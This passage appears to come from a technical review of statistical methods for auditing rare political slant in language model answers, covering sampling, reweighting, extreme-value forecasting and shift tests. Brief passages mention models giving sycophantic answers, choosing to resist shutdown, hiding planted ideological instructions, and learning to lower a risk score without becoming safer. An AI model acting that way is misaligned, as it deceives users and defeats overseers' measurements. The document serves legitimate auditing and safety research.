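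Accurate labelling could still lead to wrong conclusions. On one task, a model scored 93% on a standard accuracy measure, but its labels led to wrong conclusions half the time. The errors were no lower on tasks where human labellers agreed more. Even when a model's labels led to the right conclusion, the estimated size of the difference was off by at least 41% on average.

Some of these errors reflect only small differences between results. For example, if human labels give a p-value of 0.04 and a model's labels give 0.06, this is counted as a wrong conclusion. Error rates approached 70% near the 5% threshold, but they were still substantial far from it, and the overall estimates changed little when the researchers checked for uncertainty in the human results. The models are older than those an auditor would use now, but the researchers also removed texts on which the human labellers disagreed,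 and an audit of slant would include many such texts.

The study also shows how easily an auditor could produce a desired result. The researchers could create a false difference for 94% of the hypotheses where no difference existed, and reverse the direction of 68% of the real differences, just by choosing among the models and a few prompt wordings. They therefore recommend choosing the model and prompt before the analysis and reporting every combination tried.

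Of 21 methods tested for reducing errors, using only human labels often gave the best protection against false positives. With 100 human labels, the false-positive rate was around 10%, compared with 30–38% for methods that used model labels without correction. Two correction methods related to prediction-powered inference also reduced false positives, one of them to the intended 5%, but they could raise the share of missed differences by up to 60 percentage points. With 1,000 human labels and no model labels, the overall error rate was still about 20%.

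Those results come from labels common enough that a small sample contains many examples of each. If 1 answer in 10,000 is slanted, a random sample of 100 answers has a 99% chance of containing no slanted answers.

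## Finding rare cases with fewer samples

An auditor who samples at random spends nearly all of the labelling effort on answers without slant. A smaller sample is enough if more of its answers are slanted. To get such a sample, the auditor can draw more heavily from topics where slant is likely, or make an altered copy of the model that slants its answers more often. Slanted answers will then be much more common in the sample than in the model's normal output, so the auditor has to reweight the results to recover the true rate. Badly chosen weights can add more error than this sampling removes.

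### Testing likely topics more heavily

In stratified sampling, the auditor divides the sampling frame into groups, called strata, and draws a separate random sample from each. A small stratum can get a large sample. The auditor then weights each stratum's result by its share of all conversations:

estimate = W₁ × r₁ + W₂ × r₂ + …

where W is a stratum's share of conversations and r is the share of slanted answers in its sample.

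Suppose that 1% of conversations concern contested political topics, where the model slants 80 answers in 10,000. In the other 99%, it slants 0.2 in 10,000. The overall rate is 0.01 × 80 + 0.99 × 0.2, or about 1 in 10,000. The table shows four ways to divide a sample of 30,000 answers. The first division is roughly what random sampling would give. The last two columns are per 10,000 answers.

| Answers on contested topics | Answers on everything else | Standard error of the overall rate | Most that "everything else" could add if its sample has no slant |
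| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 300 | 29,700 | 0.58 | 1.0 |
| 5,000 | 25,000 | 0.31 | 1.2 |
| 15,000 | 15,000 | 0.37 | 2.0 |
| 29,000 | 1,000 | 1.4 | 30 |

The division in the second row is close to the best possible, and it gives an estimate as precise as one from a random sample of about 106,000 answers. Five-sixths of its answers still come from conversations where slant is least likely, because those conversations make up nearly all of the traffic.

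In the last row, the auditor neglects a stratum with a large weight. The 1,000 answers from everything else will usually contain no slant, and the estimate will be about 0.8 in 10,000, which looks accurate. But by the rule of three, slant outside the contested topics could add as much as 30 in 10,000. About one time in 50, the small sample will include a slanted answer, which adds 0.99 × 1/1,000, or 9.9 in 10,000, to the estimate. That is ten times the true overall rate. Dividing the sample this way is less precise than random sampling, even though it yields about 230 slanted answers instead of three.

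The auditor can use a classifier, even an inaccurate one, to sort the conversations into strata. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) explains that poor sorting makes the estimate less efficient but can't bias it, because people label the sampled items. An automated judge that makes too many errors to label answers may therefore still be good enough to choose which ones people read.

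The auditor can also give each conversation its own chance of selection. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Pinterest has run daily for over a year to estimate how often users see content that breaks its rules. Pinterest's safety models give each item a risk score, and an item's chance of selection rises with its score and its number of views. The system adds a small constant to every score so that no item has a zero chance. It then divides each sampled item's contribution by its chance of selection, so items that were less likely to be selected count for more. In three policy areas, these samples contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples of the same size chosen by views alone.

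Relying too heavily on the scores makes the estimate less precise. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, selecting items in proportion to their scores narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%. Selecting them in proportion to the fourth power of their scores made the interval 2.9 times as wide as proportional selection did, because the few violations with low scores then had very large weights. Making the scores worse at identifying violations did less harm, widening the interval by up to 63% while the average estimate stayed within 0.3% of the truth. In real use, a few heavily weighted items can still largely determine a day's estimate, so Pinterest has experts check them before it accepts a sudden rise.

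### Importance sampling

Choosing conversations carefully does not help much if a model slants its answers at random, since every prompt is then about equally likely to produce slant. Importance sampling changes the answers instead. For a single prompt, it works as follows:

1. Alter a copy of the model so that it gives slanted answers more often.
2. Draw k answers from the altered copy.
3. Label each answer x as slanted (h = 1) or not (h = 0).
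4. For each slanted answer, calculate the probability P(x) that the original model would produce exactly that text, and the probability Q(x) that the altered copy would. Each is the product of the probabilities of all the tokens in the answer.
5. Give each slanted answer a weight of P(x)/Q(x), add up the weights, and divide by k.

As a formula,

estimate = (1/k) × [h(x₁) × P(x₁)/Q(x₁) + … + h(x_k) × P(x_k)/Q(x_k)]

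The altered copy produces a text x with probability Q(x), so each slanted text contributes Q(x) × P(x)/Q(x) = P(x) to the estimate on average. These contributions add up to the original model's probability of slant, so the estimate is right on average, provided the altered copy can produce every slanted text that the original can.

Suppose the original model gives a one-sided summary of a ballot measure 1 time in 10,000, while the altered copy does so 1 time in 5. If the alteration makes every one-sided summary more likely by the same factor, each one-sided summary has a weight of 0.0001/0.2 = 0.0005. Among 500 answers from the copy, about 100 will be one-sided, and the estimate will be 100 × 0.0005/500 = 0.0001. Its standard error would be about 9% of the rate. Random sampling from the original would need 1.25 million answers to be as precise.

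The actual savings are much smaller because the weights vary. If the altered copy makes each of an answer's 300 tokens just 1% more likely, the answer becomes about 20 times as likely. Two equally slanted answers can therefore have very different weights, and one with a large weight can determine most of the estimate, as with the single slanted answer from the neglected stratum.

### How well importance sampling has worked

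Angell and colleagues used this method to estimate how often language models give harmful answers. They altered the internal activity of a copy of each model to make harmful answers more common. A stronger alteration produces more harmful answers, but it also makes the copy less like the original, so the weights vary more. They therefore searched for a strength that balanced these two effects, and blended the copy with the original to keep the weights from varying too much.

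For most requests, their estimates from 1,000 altered answers per request agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary ones. They report that, overall, importance sampling needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than random sampling, and that 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000.

The evidence is weakest at such low rates, because the ordinary samples were too small to check the estimates there. If the true probability is 1 in 10,000, a sample of 10,000 ordinary answers has a 37% chance of containing no harmful answer. The researchers left requests with no harmful answers out of the comparison. They acknowledge that their reference estimates are less reliable for very rare harms.

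The experiment closest to political slant measured sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The researchers asked two models 20 leading questions, such as whether they agreed that a nine-to-five working day is outdated. They used leading questions because an ordinary prompt has a negligible chance of producing a sycophantic answer. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as random sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger when sycophantic answers were rarer.

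Even a precise estimate for one prompt may not hold for similar prompts. Angell and colleagues had Grok 3 reword 309 of the harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the models. The rewordings often changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated probability was about 1 in a million with the original wording and 19% with one of the rewordings. Importance sampling reduces the number of answers needed per prompt, but the auditor still has to test many prompts.

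*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) later compared the method with a new one that uses only the original model, and the results were less favourable to the earlier method. The new method generates many answers in parallel and pauses at intervals to group the unfinished answers by how likely they seem to end in the rare event. It copies answers in the promising groups and drops some from the others, then adjusts the answers' weights so that each group still represents the same total probability.

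One of Liu and colleagues' tests used a small story-writing model that produced a toxic story about 1.2 times in 100,000. With 14,336 samples per run, estimates from Angell and colleagues' importance sampling method had a standard deviation of 3.7 in 100,000 across 40 runs, worse than the roughly 2.9 expected from random sampling with the same number of samples. The best version of Liu and colleagues' new method gave 2.0, as good as random sampling with about twice as many samples. In a second test, on three kinds of harmful request to Llama-3.1-8B, the average estimates were off by 31% to 129% with Angell and colleagues' method and by 14% to 26% with the new one. The exact ranking is uncertain because Liu and colleagues were comparing a rival method with their own and made only five runs of the second test. But the results show that an auditor can't assume a new task will need ten times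 fewer samples.

They also found that reusing samples after widening a definition can produce an underestimate, which matters for slant because people disagree about what counts as slant. After estimating how often the story model produced highly toxic text, they lowered the toxicity threshold and reused the same samples. The true rate under the wider definition was 28.9 in 100,000, but the older method estimated 12.1 because its altered model had concentrated on the most toxic stories. The versions of the new method that used the model's internal activity were within about 2% of the true rate. An auditor who steers a model towards answers that omit one side's arguments could similarly underestimate slant if critics later want to count loaded words too. The auditor would probably need to draw new samples.

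Importance sampling has also been applied to prompts. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) draws more of the prompts that seem likely to trigger a particular output, then reweights the results. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, report that for the rarest outputs, between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, such searches often find no triggering prompt and return an estimate of zero. A method based on the model's internal activity avoids zeros but tends to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu argue that the choice of method should depend on which error would do more harm. In an audit of slant, an underestimate would give false reassurance, while an overestimate could lead people to accuse a developer unfairly.

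Finding no slanted outputs in a targeted search is much weaker evidence that slant is rare than finding none in a random sample. The rule of three does not apply, because the search may have missed the cases where slant occurs.

### Forecasting from the most extreme prompts

An auditor can also forecast rare slant without having seen a slanted answer. Engineers use extreme value theory to estimate the size of a once-a-century flood from a few decades of records. Jones and colleagues use the same theory to predict how a model will respond to the worst of many thousands of prompts after testing only hundreds.

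They start by measuring the elicitation probability p of every test prompt, which can be informative even if no sampled answer shows the behaviour. They convert each probability into a score,

ψ = −log(−log p)

and take the ten highest scores. If S is the share of prompts that score above ψ, extreme value theory suggests that for high scores, log S is close to a straight line:

log S = aψ + b

The researchers fit a and b to the ten scores. They forecast the highest score among n prompts by setting S to 1/n, which gives ψ = −(log n + b)/a. They then convert that score back into a probability.

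Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, 1 in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and 1 in 1,000 has a probability of at least 10⁻⁴. As the prompts become ten times rarer, the size of the exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4. If ψ follows a straight line, each further tenfold increase in rarity shrinks the exponent by another third, to 2.67 for 1 prompt in 10,000 and 1.78 for 1 in 100,000. The worst of 100,000 prompts should therefore have an elicitation probability of about 10^(−1.78), or 1.7%.

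Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics, with up to 100,000 generated prompts for each. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual probability. Across all the sizes they tried, 72% were. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

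These forecasts are about the worst prompt, whereas a base rate is an average over all prompts. The researchers also forecast the chance of at least one harmful output when a model answers each of many prompts once, which is closer to what an auditor of slant wants to know. With 1,000 test prompts, the typical error was a factor of about 19. A developer could use a forecast this imprecise as a warning that a problem may appear at scale, but not to distinguish a slant rate of 1 in 10,000 from one of 2 in 10,000.

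Most of the misuse experiments measured the probability of one specific sentence, which a computer can calculate without sampling any answers. Slant has no such sentence, because an answer can favour one side in countless ways. The auditor would have to estimate each prompt's elicitation probability by sampling, which takes many samples when the probability is small. Importance sampling could reduce that number, and Angell and colleagues tried using its estimates to predict the worst case among new prompts. The predictions were accurate, but the new set was only about 2.3 times as large as the test set. They also split the reworded requests at random, so versions of the same request could appear in both sets.

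The forecast also assumes that test prompts and users' prompts come from the same distribution. Even when they do, a small test set may miss a rare kind of prompt. If 1 user in 10,000 mentions owning a restaurant and only those users get slanted answers, a test of 900 prompts has about a 9% chance of including such a user, so the line fitted to those prompts would usually not reflect the slanted answers. A set of 90,000 prompts is almost certain to include several such users.

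*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) found that the forecasts can be badly wrong on real prompts. The paper used WildChat messages marked as toxic and measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast for the worst prompt was too low for all eleven models tested. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, a forecast from 250 prompts for a set of 2,050 was too low by a factor of about 60. This result is more worrying than that of Jones and colleagues because the prompts came from real users and the forecast was for a set only about eight times larger than the sample.

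Schwarzer and Niekum suggest training models so that the forecasts become more accurate, but they warn that a model trained on a risk score may learn to lower the score without becoming safer. Training on a slant score would carry the same danger.

### Applying these methods to political slant

No published study seems to use importance sampling or extreme-value forecasting to estimate how often rare political slant occurs. The closest work shows that researchers can make a model's answers more partisan, which is the first step in importance sampling.

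*The Amplifying Mirror* (Tam, 2026) used 190,491 tweets by members of Congress to find a pattern in Llama 3.1 8B's internal activity that distinguishes Republican from Democratic text. Shifting the activity toward one side or the other changed the model's answers to 150 political prompts. For example, the model described Medicare for All as more equitable in one case and as a nightmare for taxpayers in the other. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) also shifted models' political leanings in experiments with seven models and 14 languages. Neither study calculated how likely the unmodified model was to give such answers.

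Tam's results also suggest why that step may be difficult. The altered model often invented quotations from real politicians and commentators. If the original model almost never does this, those samples would have tiny weights and add little to the estimate. The alteration could also have the wrong effect, as when Tam pushed the model to the right on repealing Obamacare and it argued against repeal. A copy that fails to produce the original's own kinds of slant will usually give an estimate that is too low.

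An altered copy that slants mostly in one direction can also hide slant in the other. Suppose a model slants left in 1 answer in 20,000 and right in another 1 in 20,000, for a total of 1 in 10,000. The auditor alters a copy so that it slants left in 20% of answers and right in only one in a million. A sample of 500 answers from the copy will almost never include one that slants right, so the estimate will be close to 1 in 20,000, half the true rate, and the model will appear to slant only left. In the rare sample that does include a right-slanting answer, that answer's weight of 50 raises the estimate to about 10%. The auditor should make two altered copies, one for each direction, and use each to estimate only its own kind of slant.

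Reducing the sample to 500 answers lets people read all of them, but each labelling mistake then has a larger effect on the estimate. If the altered copy gives neutral answers 80% of the time, a neutral answer has a weight of about 1.25. Mislabelling one as slanted adds 1.25/500, or 25 in 10,000, to an estimate that should be 1 in 10,000. At least two people should therefore check every answer labelled slanted that has a large weight, much as Pinterest's experts do. An automated judge with 99% specificity would be no more useful than it is with random sampling, because the reweighting restores its false flags to their original share.

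Forecasting would be easiest to try on multiple-choice questions, where a computer can calculate the probability of each option. Jones and colleagues forecast misaligned actions, such as resisting a shutdown, by pairing two-option questions with about 100,000 system prompts. Their forecasts of the highest probability of the misaligned option were off by 5 percentage points on average. A developer could use the same design with political questions, though a model's choice between two options may not predict how it writes a summary. The prompts would also have to resemble those of real users, including any mention of the user's politics. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, such mentions shifted the answers sharply.

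Longer conversations and written reasoning make importance sampling harder. Angell and colleagues explain that when a model reasons in writing, the weight has to cover both the reasoning and the answer. In a conversation, they say, it has to cover every reply, and the user has to be simulated realistically. They haven't tested either extension. Longer text also means multiplying more probabilities together, which would probably make the weights vary even more.

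Access is the main obstacle for outside auditors. The method from Angell and colleagues needs the model's weights, the numbers set during training, both to alter the model and to calculate the probabilities. Developers have the weights of their own models, and anyone can download those of open models such as Llama and Qwen. An outside auditor of a closed model usually has neither the weights nor the full token probabilities, but can still use stratified sampling, because its corrections depend only on how the auditor chose the conversations.

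## Testing whether the whole distribution of answers has shifted

The methods so far all need a judge to decide which answers are slanted. An auditor can postpone that decision by asking a model the same questions at two times and testing whether the two sets of answers differ. If the developer told the model to favour one party between those times, the answers should change. The test works well when most answers change, but poorly when slant affects only a few.

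### How the permutation test works

Kröger and Barkett (2025), in *Don't Change My View*, apply such a test to ideological steering. They took it from Levin and colleagues, who designed it to find out whether a company was using someone else's system prompt. It works as follows:

1. Write a few open-ended questions on a topic. Kröger and Barkett had GPT-4o write five for each experiment.
2. Ask the model each question k times and save the answers as a baseline. Later, ask each question k times again.
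3. Turn every answer into an embedding, a list of hundreds of numbers that a separate language model computes from the text. Texts with similar content get similar lists.
4. Average the baseline embeddings to get a list a, and average the later ones to get a list b. Calculate their cosine similarity, (a · b) / (|a| × |b|), which is 1 when the two averages point in the same direction and lower when they diverge.
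5. For each question, pool the 2k answers, shuffle them, and deal them into two new groups of k. Calculate the similarity again, and repeat the shuffling many times.
6. Take as the p-value the share of shuffles that give a similarity as low as the real one or lower.

If the model has not changed, which answers came first doesn't matter, so the real similarity should be typical of those from the shuffles. If only 8 of 1,000 shuffles give a similarity as low as the real one, the p-value is 0.008, and an auditor working at the 5% level would report a change.

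The auditor shuffles within each question because answers about school prayer and answers about pandemics have very different embeddings. Shuffling all the answers together would give some groups more answers about school prayer than other groups. The similarities from the shuffles would then vary more, making a real change harder to distinguish from chance.

### Experiments with planted instructions

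Kröger and Barkett collected one batch of answers under a neutral system prompt and a second batch under the same prompt with an ideological instruction added. As controls, they compared batches produced under identical system prompts, where any shift detected would be a false positive.

In the religion experiment, the instruction gave the model one of 20 worldviews, such as Catholic, atheist or Scientologist. The questions included whether religious traditions should influence national laws. In the conspiracy experiment, the instruction made the model sympathetic to one of 20 political controversies, such as the claim that NASA staged the Moon landing, and told it not to mention this openly. The questions were about general politics, such as the government's role in reducing inequality. The third experiment used the long system prompt xAI published for Grok 4 and a version the researchers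 rewrote to favour a conservative Christian worldview.

| Experiment | Model | Changes detected | False positives in controls | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Religion | GPT-4o mini | 73 of 77 | 1 of 23 | 95% |
| Religion | GPT-4o | 73 of 77 | 1 of 23 | 95% |
| Religion | Claude Sonnet 4 | 76 of 77 | 1 of 23 | 98% |
| Conspiracy | GPT-4o mini | 62 of 62 | 0 of 38 | 100% |
| Conspiracy | GPT-4o | 62 of 62 | 1 of 38 | 99% |
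| Conspiracy | Claude Sonnet 4 | 61 of 62 | 1 of 38 | 98% |
| Grok 4 prompt | Grok 4 | 37 of 37 | 0 of 13 | 100% |

In total, the test missed 10 of 454 changes and gave 5 false positives in 196 controls. The false-positive rate was 2.6%, below the 5% the researchers had allowed.

The conspiracy results look the most impressive because the questions did not mention the controversies, but it is unclear how much of the detected change was ideological. The instructions that added an ideology also gave the model a new persona, such as a trusted member of a close-knit community, and some asked for a refined tone. A new persona could change the wording of answers whatever the ideology, and no control added a persona without an ideology. In the Grok experiment, all 37 detections involved the same rewritten prompt, so they show that the test can reliably detect that change, but not how it would perform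 on other changes.

The planted instructions also applied to every answer in the second batch, so the results don't show that the test can detect slant in 1 answer out of 100, let alone 1 in 10,000. The paper doesn't report how many answers the researchers collected per question, so readers can't calculate the smallest shift the experiments could have detected.

### Why rare slant barely moves the average

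Suppose the auditor gives each answer a single score, measured along the direction in which slanted answers differ from ordinary ones. Ordinary answers to a question have an average score of μ and a standard deviation of σ. After an update, a share e of the answers shifts by d standard deviations and the rest stay as they were. The new average is

(1 − e) × μ + e × (μ + dσ) = μ + edσ

so it has moved by only ed standard deviations. Substituting this shift into the formula for comparing two average scores gives the number of answers needed per group for 80% power:

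n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / (edσ)² ≈ 15.7 / (ed)²

For 90% power, the 0.84 becomes 1.28, according to *Statistical primer*, a guide to sample-size calculations, and the 15.7 becomes 21.

If 1% of answers shift by one standard deviation, the auditor needs about 157,000 answers from each period to detect the change. With a judge that classified every answer correctly, the auditor would have a 95% chance of finding at least one slanted answer among 300. If the old model had no slant, the auditor could use the same judge to show that the model had changed with only about 790 answers from each period.

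| Share of answers that shift | Answers a perfect judge needs to find one case | Answers per group to detect the change in the average, if d = 1 | The same, if d = 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 29 | 1,570 | 174 |
| 1% | 300 | 157,000 | 17,400 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 15.7 million | 1.7 million |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 1.57 billion | 174 million |

When slant becomes ten times rarer, the judge needs ten times as many answers, but the comparison of averages needs a hundred times as many. But if every answer shifts by one standard deviation, about 16 answers per group are enough. That is three or four answers to each of five questions, which helps explain why Kröger and Barkett's test did so well.

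These figures apply only if the auditor knows which direction to measure. The real test would probably need more answers, because it uses cosine similarity, which combines the shift in that direction with random variation in hundreds of others.

Other measures of distance have the same weakness. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, use the maximum mean discrepancy, which compares how similar answers are within each set with how similar they are between the two sets. If a share e of the new answers comes from a slanted distribution and the rest from the old one, the squared discrepancy is e² times its value when all the new answers are slanted, or one ten-thousandth of that value when e is 1%. Their test had a median power of 77.4% with an average of only 10 answers per prompt, but the changes it detected, such as storing the model's weights less precisely, could affect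 every answer.

Averaging over topics can also hide a shift. Kaplan, in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, trained small models on harmful medical advice and looked for changes in other behaviour. In a preliminary run, the overall score across seven kinds of behaviour did not move, although two had clearly shifted. An auditor can avoid this by testing topics separately. If only one topic in 100 is slanted, and every answer on that topic shifts by one standard deviation, 16 answers per group on that topic are enough to detect the shift.

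The largest shifts in a first test may be partly due to chance, so the auditor should retest those topics with new questions. Kaplan did this for a measure of self-interested behaviour. The share of acceptable answers fell by about 18 percentage points in the preliminary run and by 12 with the new questions.

### When the change is in style

A test that compares whole answers can detect any change in them, political or not. Kröger and Barkett acknowledge that even typos in a system prompt can produce a detectable shift. Gao and colleagues' test detected a change in how a model continued Wikipedia passages after they trained it further on computer code. They also found that 11 of 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models gave answers with a different distribution from Meta's own version.

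A shift in the answers may also come from a change of hardware. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitoring system that sends 800 short requests to a model every few hours and shuffles the answers within each prompt, much as Kröger and Barkett do. In December 2025, the system detected a change in a model hosted by the company Parasail, which confirmed that it had switched hardware providers after a machine failed. For another provider of the same model, nearly every check in November triggered an alarm.

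The embeddings contribute to this problem. *Focus On Facts* (2026) points out that models for measuring similarity of meaning encode style and content in the same list of numbers. Embedding models can also be bad at distinguishing the two sides of an argument. In *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval*, Sparacino, Toni and Dejl (2026) tested three of them on finding arguments for or against a claim. With the best, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, 39.7% of the arguments found were on the right topic but took the wrong side.

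Answers for and against rent control may therefore have similar embeddings, and switching from paragraphs to bullet points might change an embedding more than switching sides. That experiment tested searches rather than comparisons of averages, so it doesn't show how often the permutation test would miss a political shift. Further training cut the error to 2%, but on another set of arguments it raised the share that took the right side on the wrong topic from 5.6% to 12.9%.

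To find out how much style affects the test, an auditor can make changes with no political content, such as telling the model to write shorter answers, and see how often the test detects them. Comparing something more specific than the whole text also helps. *You've Changed* (2025) compares one measurable feature of the text at a time, so the auditor knows which feature has changed. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2024) scores each answer for the behaviour of interest, then compares the two sets of scores. Even a weak measure can reveal a change if it is correlated with the behaviour, but according to the paper, a positive result may come from something unrelated. Kröger and Barkett suggest comparing the answers with the positions of political parties, though they think existing tests of this kind cost too much to run often and may miss subtle changes in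 framing.

Even a real change in political content may not come from the developer. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) followed chatbots' political judgments for 30 days before the November 2026 midterm elections. For most chatbots, the average difference between two scores for the same presidential action grew only slightly as the time between them increased. For Mistral, it grew from 0.67 to about 1.0 points, mostly because of one mid-month change to its system. But according to the paper, chatbots with web search can also respond to shifts in the news and public opinion. An auditor who wants to detect changes by the developer should turn web search off where possible.

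### Slant that was there from the start

Comparing a model's answers over time can only detect a change, so a match is no evidence that the original answers were balanced. If the model already slants its answers when the auditor collects the baseline, and continues to do so, later answers will match the baseline. A baseline collected late in the gradual rollout of a slanted version would have the same problem.

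The auditor also has to save the baseline ahead of time. *Silent Updates* (2026) notes that developers often change models without telling users. They may also withdraw the old version. Timoneda compared conversations about abortion with Grok 3 in February 2026 and Grok 4.3 in July. Grok 3 took a position in at most 8% of its answers to the test question and the first request for a direct answer. Grok 4.3 no longer accommodated liberal users, but still accommodated conservatives. Grok 3 is no longer available, so this comparison was possible only because Timoneda had kept the February conversations.

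An auditor without an earlier baseline can look for slant by comparing a model's answers to different versions of a prompt. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) compares the distributions of answers before and after a change to the input. An auditor could use this design to compare the answers that liberal and conservative users receive, but would miss a model that gives both the same slanted answer.

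A change can also be invisible under one setting and obvious under another. One of Kaplan's models could reason in writing before answering. After training in which 75% of the medical advice was harmful, it gave about as many acceptable answers on self-interest with reasoning on as a model trained only on good advice. With reasoning off, its share of acceptable answers was 30 percentage points lower. A test that compared only answers collected with reasoning on would probably have missed the change.

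### Tests that focus on the most unusual answers

An average mostly reflects ordinary answers, which contain no information about rare slant. An auditor can instead count the answers with extreme scores. Suppose scores follow a bell curve and 1% of the new model's answers shift upward by three standard deviations. Out of 10,000 answers, about 63 from the new model would score more than three standard deviations above the old model's average, compared with 13 or 14 from the old model. Detecting this shift with 80% power takes about 2,400 answers per group when counting extreme scores and 17,400 when comparing averages.

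The gain depends on the size of the shift. If the same 1% of answers shifts by only one standard deviation, most of them still fall within the range of ordinary answers, and even the best cut-off requires about 170,000 answers per group, slightly more than comparing averages does.

The auditor usually doesn't know how large the shift is, and so can't choose the best cut-off in advance. Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, solve this by trying many cut-offs. The name comes from the statistician John Tukey, who told of a young psychologist pleased to have found 11 significant results in 250 tests at the 5% level, when chance alone would produce 12.5. Higher criticism checks whether there are more significant results than chance would produce, at every level α up to some maximum:

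HC = largest value of √n × (share of results significant at α − α) / √(α × (1 − α))

Here each of the n results is one new answer, and its p-value is the chance that an ordinary answer would score at least as high. The auditor compares HC with the values it takes when nothing has changed, to account for the many cut-offs tried.

Donoho and Jin prove that in very large samples this method can detect a shift whenever any test could, even a test designed with full knowledge of the shift's size and the share of answers affected. Every test fails when the shift is below a certain size. For 10 slanted answers in 10,000, their formula puts that minimum at about 2.1 standard deviations. Real audits would need a much larger shift, because the theorem describes what happens as the sample grows without limit. At 2.1 standard deviations, the ten slanted answers would add only about two to the 13 or 14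 ordinary answers beyond three standard deviations, too few to distinguish from chance.

Higher criticism can also compare word counts. *Higher Criticism to Compare Two Large Frequency Tables* (Donoho and Kipnis, 2020) adapts it to cases where a few words have become slightly more or less common and nobody knows which. Suppose a word appears 30 times in the old answers and 50 times in the same amount of new text. Its p-value is about 0.03, which means little among 10,000 words, since about 300 would reach that level by chance. But if 450 words reached it, the excess would be clear. The method suits slant made up of many small word choices, though a change of style would alter word counts too. Words also tend to occur together, so the auditor should shuffle whole answers between the old and new sets to see how large an excess chance can produce.

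*Finding associations in a heterogeneous setting* (Mezlini, Das and Goldenberg, 2021) addresses a similar problem in genetics, where a gene may behave abnormally in only some patients with a disease, so comparing averages can miss the effect. Its test ranks patients and healthy people by the gene's activity and checks whether there are more patients than expected near one end, giving extreme values more weight. In a simulation with 400 people per group, where the gene's activity was shifted by two standard deviations in 10% of patients, the test detected 65% of the affected genes, while the t-test, which compares averages, detected 17%.

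The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test detected only 2%. It measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, and *You've Changed* and *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* both use it. In principle it can detect a change of any shape, but a few extreme values barely move the cumulative distribution. The new test lost its advantage over the t-test once 70% or more of the patients had shifted, and no test detected anything when the affected share or the sample was too small.

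The best test also depends on how scores are distributed when there is no shift. Arias-Castro and Ying (2018) show in *Detection of Sparse Mixtures* that higher criticism falls short of the theoretical limit if that distribution makes extreme scores fairly common. A scan statistic, which searches for a range of scores containing more results than expected, reaches the limit.

All these tests of extreme scores need a score that places slanted answers far from ordinary ones. An embedding has no natural high or low end, so the auditor has to choose a measure, such as an answer's distance from the average baseline answer to the same question. If embeddings barely distinguish the two sides of a dispute, slanted answers will not be extreme on that measure. Refusals and replies in the wrong language will be extreme, so people still have to read the extreme answers to find out whether any are slanted.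 In the example with 10,000 answers, they would read about 63, of which about 50 would be slanted.

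## Finding topics or models with disproportionate slant

An auditor may also want to know which of 100 topics, or which of a dozen models, draws the most slant. Several measures of disproportionality used by drug-safety analysts can help answer this. An auditor who draws a sample can compare rates of slant directly, so the measures are most useful for user complaints and incident reports.

### Four measures of the same excess

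Suppose an audit covers 500,000 answers, of which 20,000 are about immigration. The judge flags 12 of the immigration answers and 60 of the others.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Immigration | a = 12 | b = 19,988 | 20,000 |
| All other topics | c = 60 | d = 479,940 | 480,000 |
| Total | 72 | 499,928 | 500,000 |

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) divides the flagged share of one group by the flagged share of everything else:

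PRR = [a/(a + b)] / [c/(c + d)] = (12/20,000) / (60/480,000) = 4.8

The reporting odds ratio (ROR) compares odds, the number of flagged answers for each unflagged one:

ROR = (a/b) / (c/d) = 4.8

The two ratios agree because slant is rare, which makes b almost equal to a + b. They differ when slant is common. If the judge flagged 40% of one group and 20% of the rest, the PRR would be 2 and the ROR about 2.7.

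Tan, Markatou and Chakraborty (2026), in *A Review of Statistical Methods for Spontaneous Reporting System Data Mining*, give an approximate 95% confidence interval for the PRR. Its ends are

PRR × e^(±1.96 × √(1/a − 1/(a + b) + 1/c − 1/(c + d)))

which here gives 2.6 to 8.9. The 12 immigration flags account for about five-sixths of the variance under the square root, so adding more answers on other topics would hardly narrow the interval.

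Published PRRs may not be comparable, because they depend on how the table is laid out. Tan and colleagues swap the rows and columns, so their PRR divides immigration's share of the flagged answers by its share of the unflagged ones. With the same data, this changes the PRR from 4.8 to 4.2 but leaves the ROR unchanged.

The other two measures start from an expected count, the number of flags immigration would have if its rate matched that of the whole audit:

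E = (a + b) × (a + c) / N = 20,000 × 72 / 500,000 = 2.88

where N is the total number of answers. The observed count of 12 is 4.2 times the expected count. This is lower than the PRR because the 72 flags used to calculate E include immigration's own 12.

The information component (IC) is the logarithm of this ratio to base 2, after adding one half to both counts. Norén (2011), in *Potential pitfalls in disproportionality analysis*, gives the formula, with O for the observed count:

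IC = log₂[(O + ½) / (E + ½)] = log₂(12.5/3.38) ≈ 1.9

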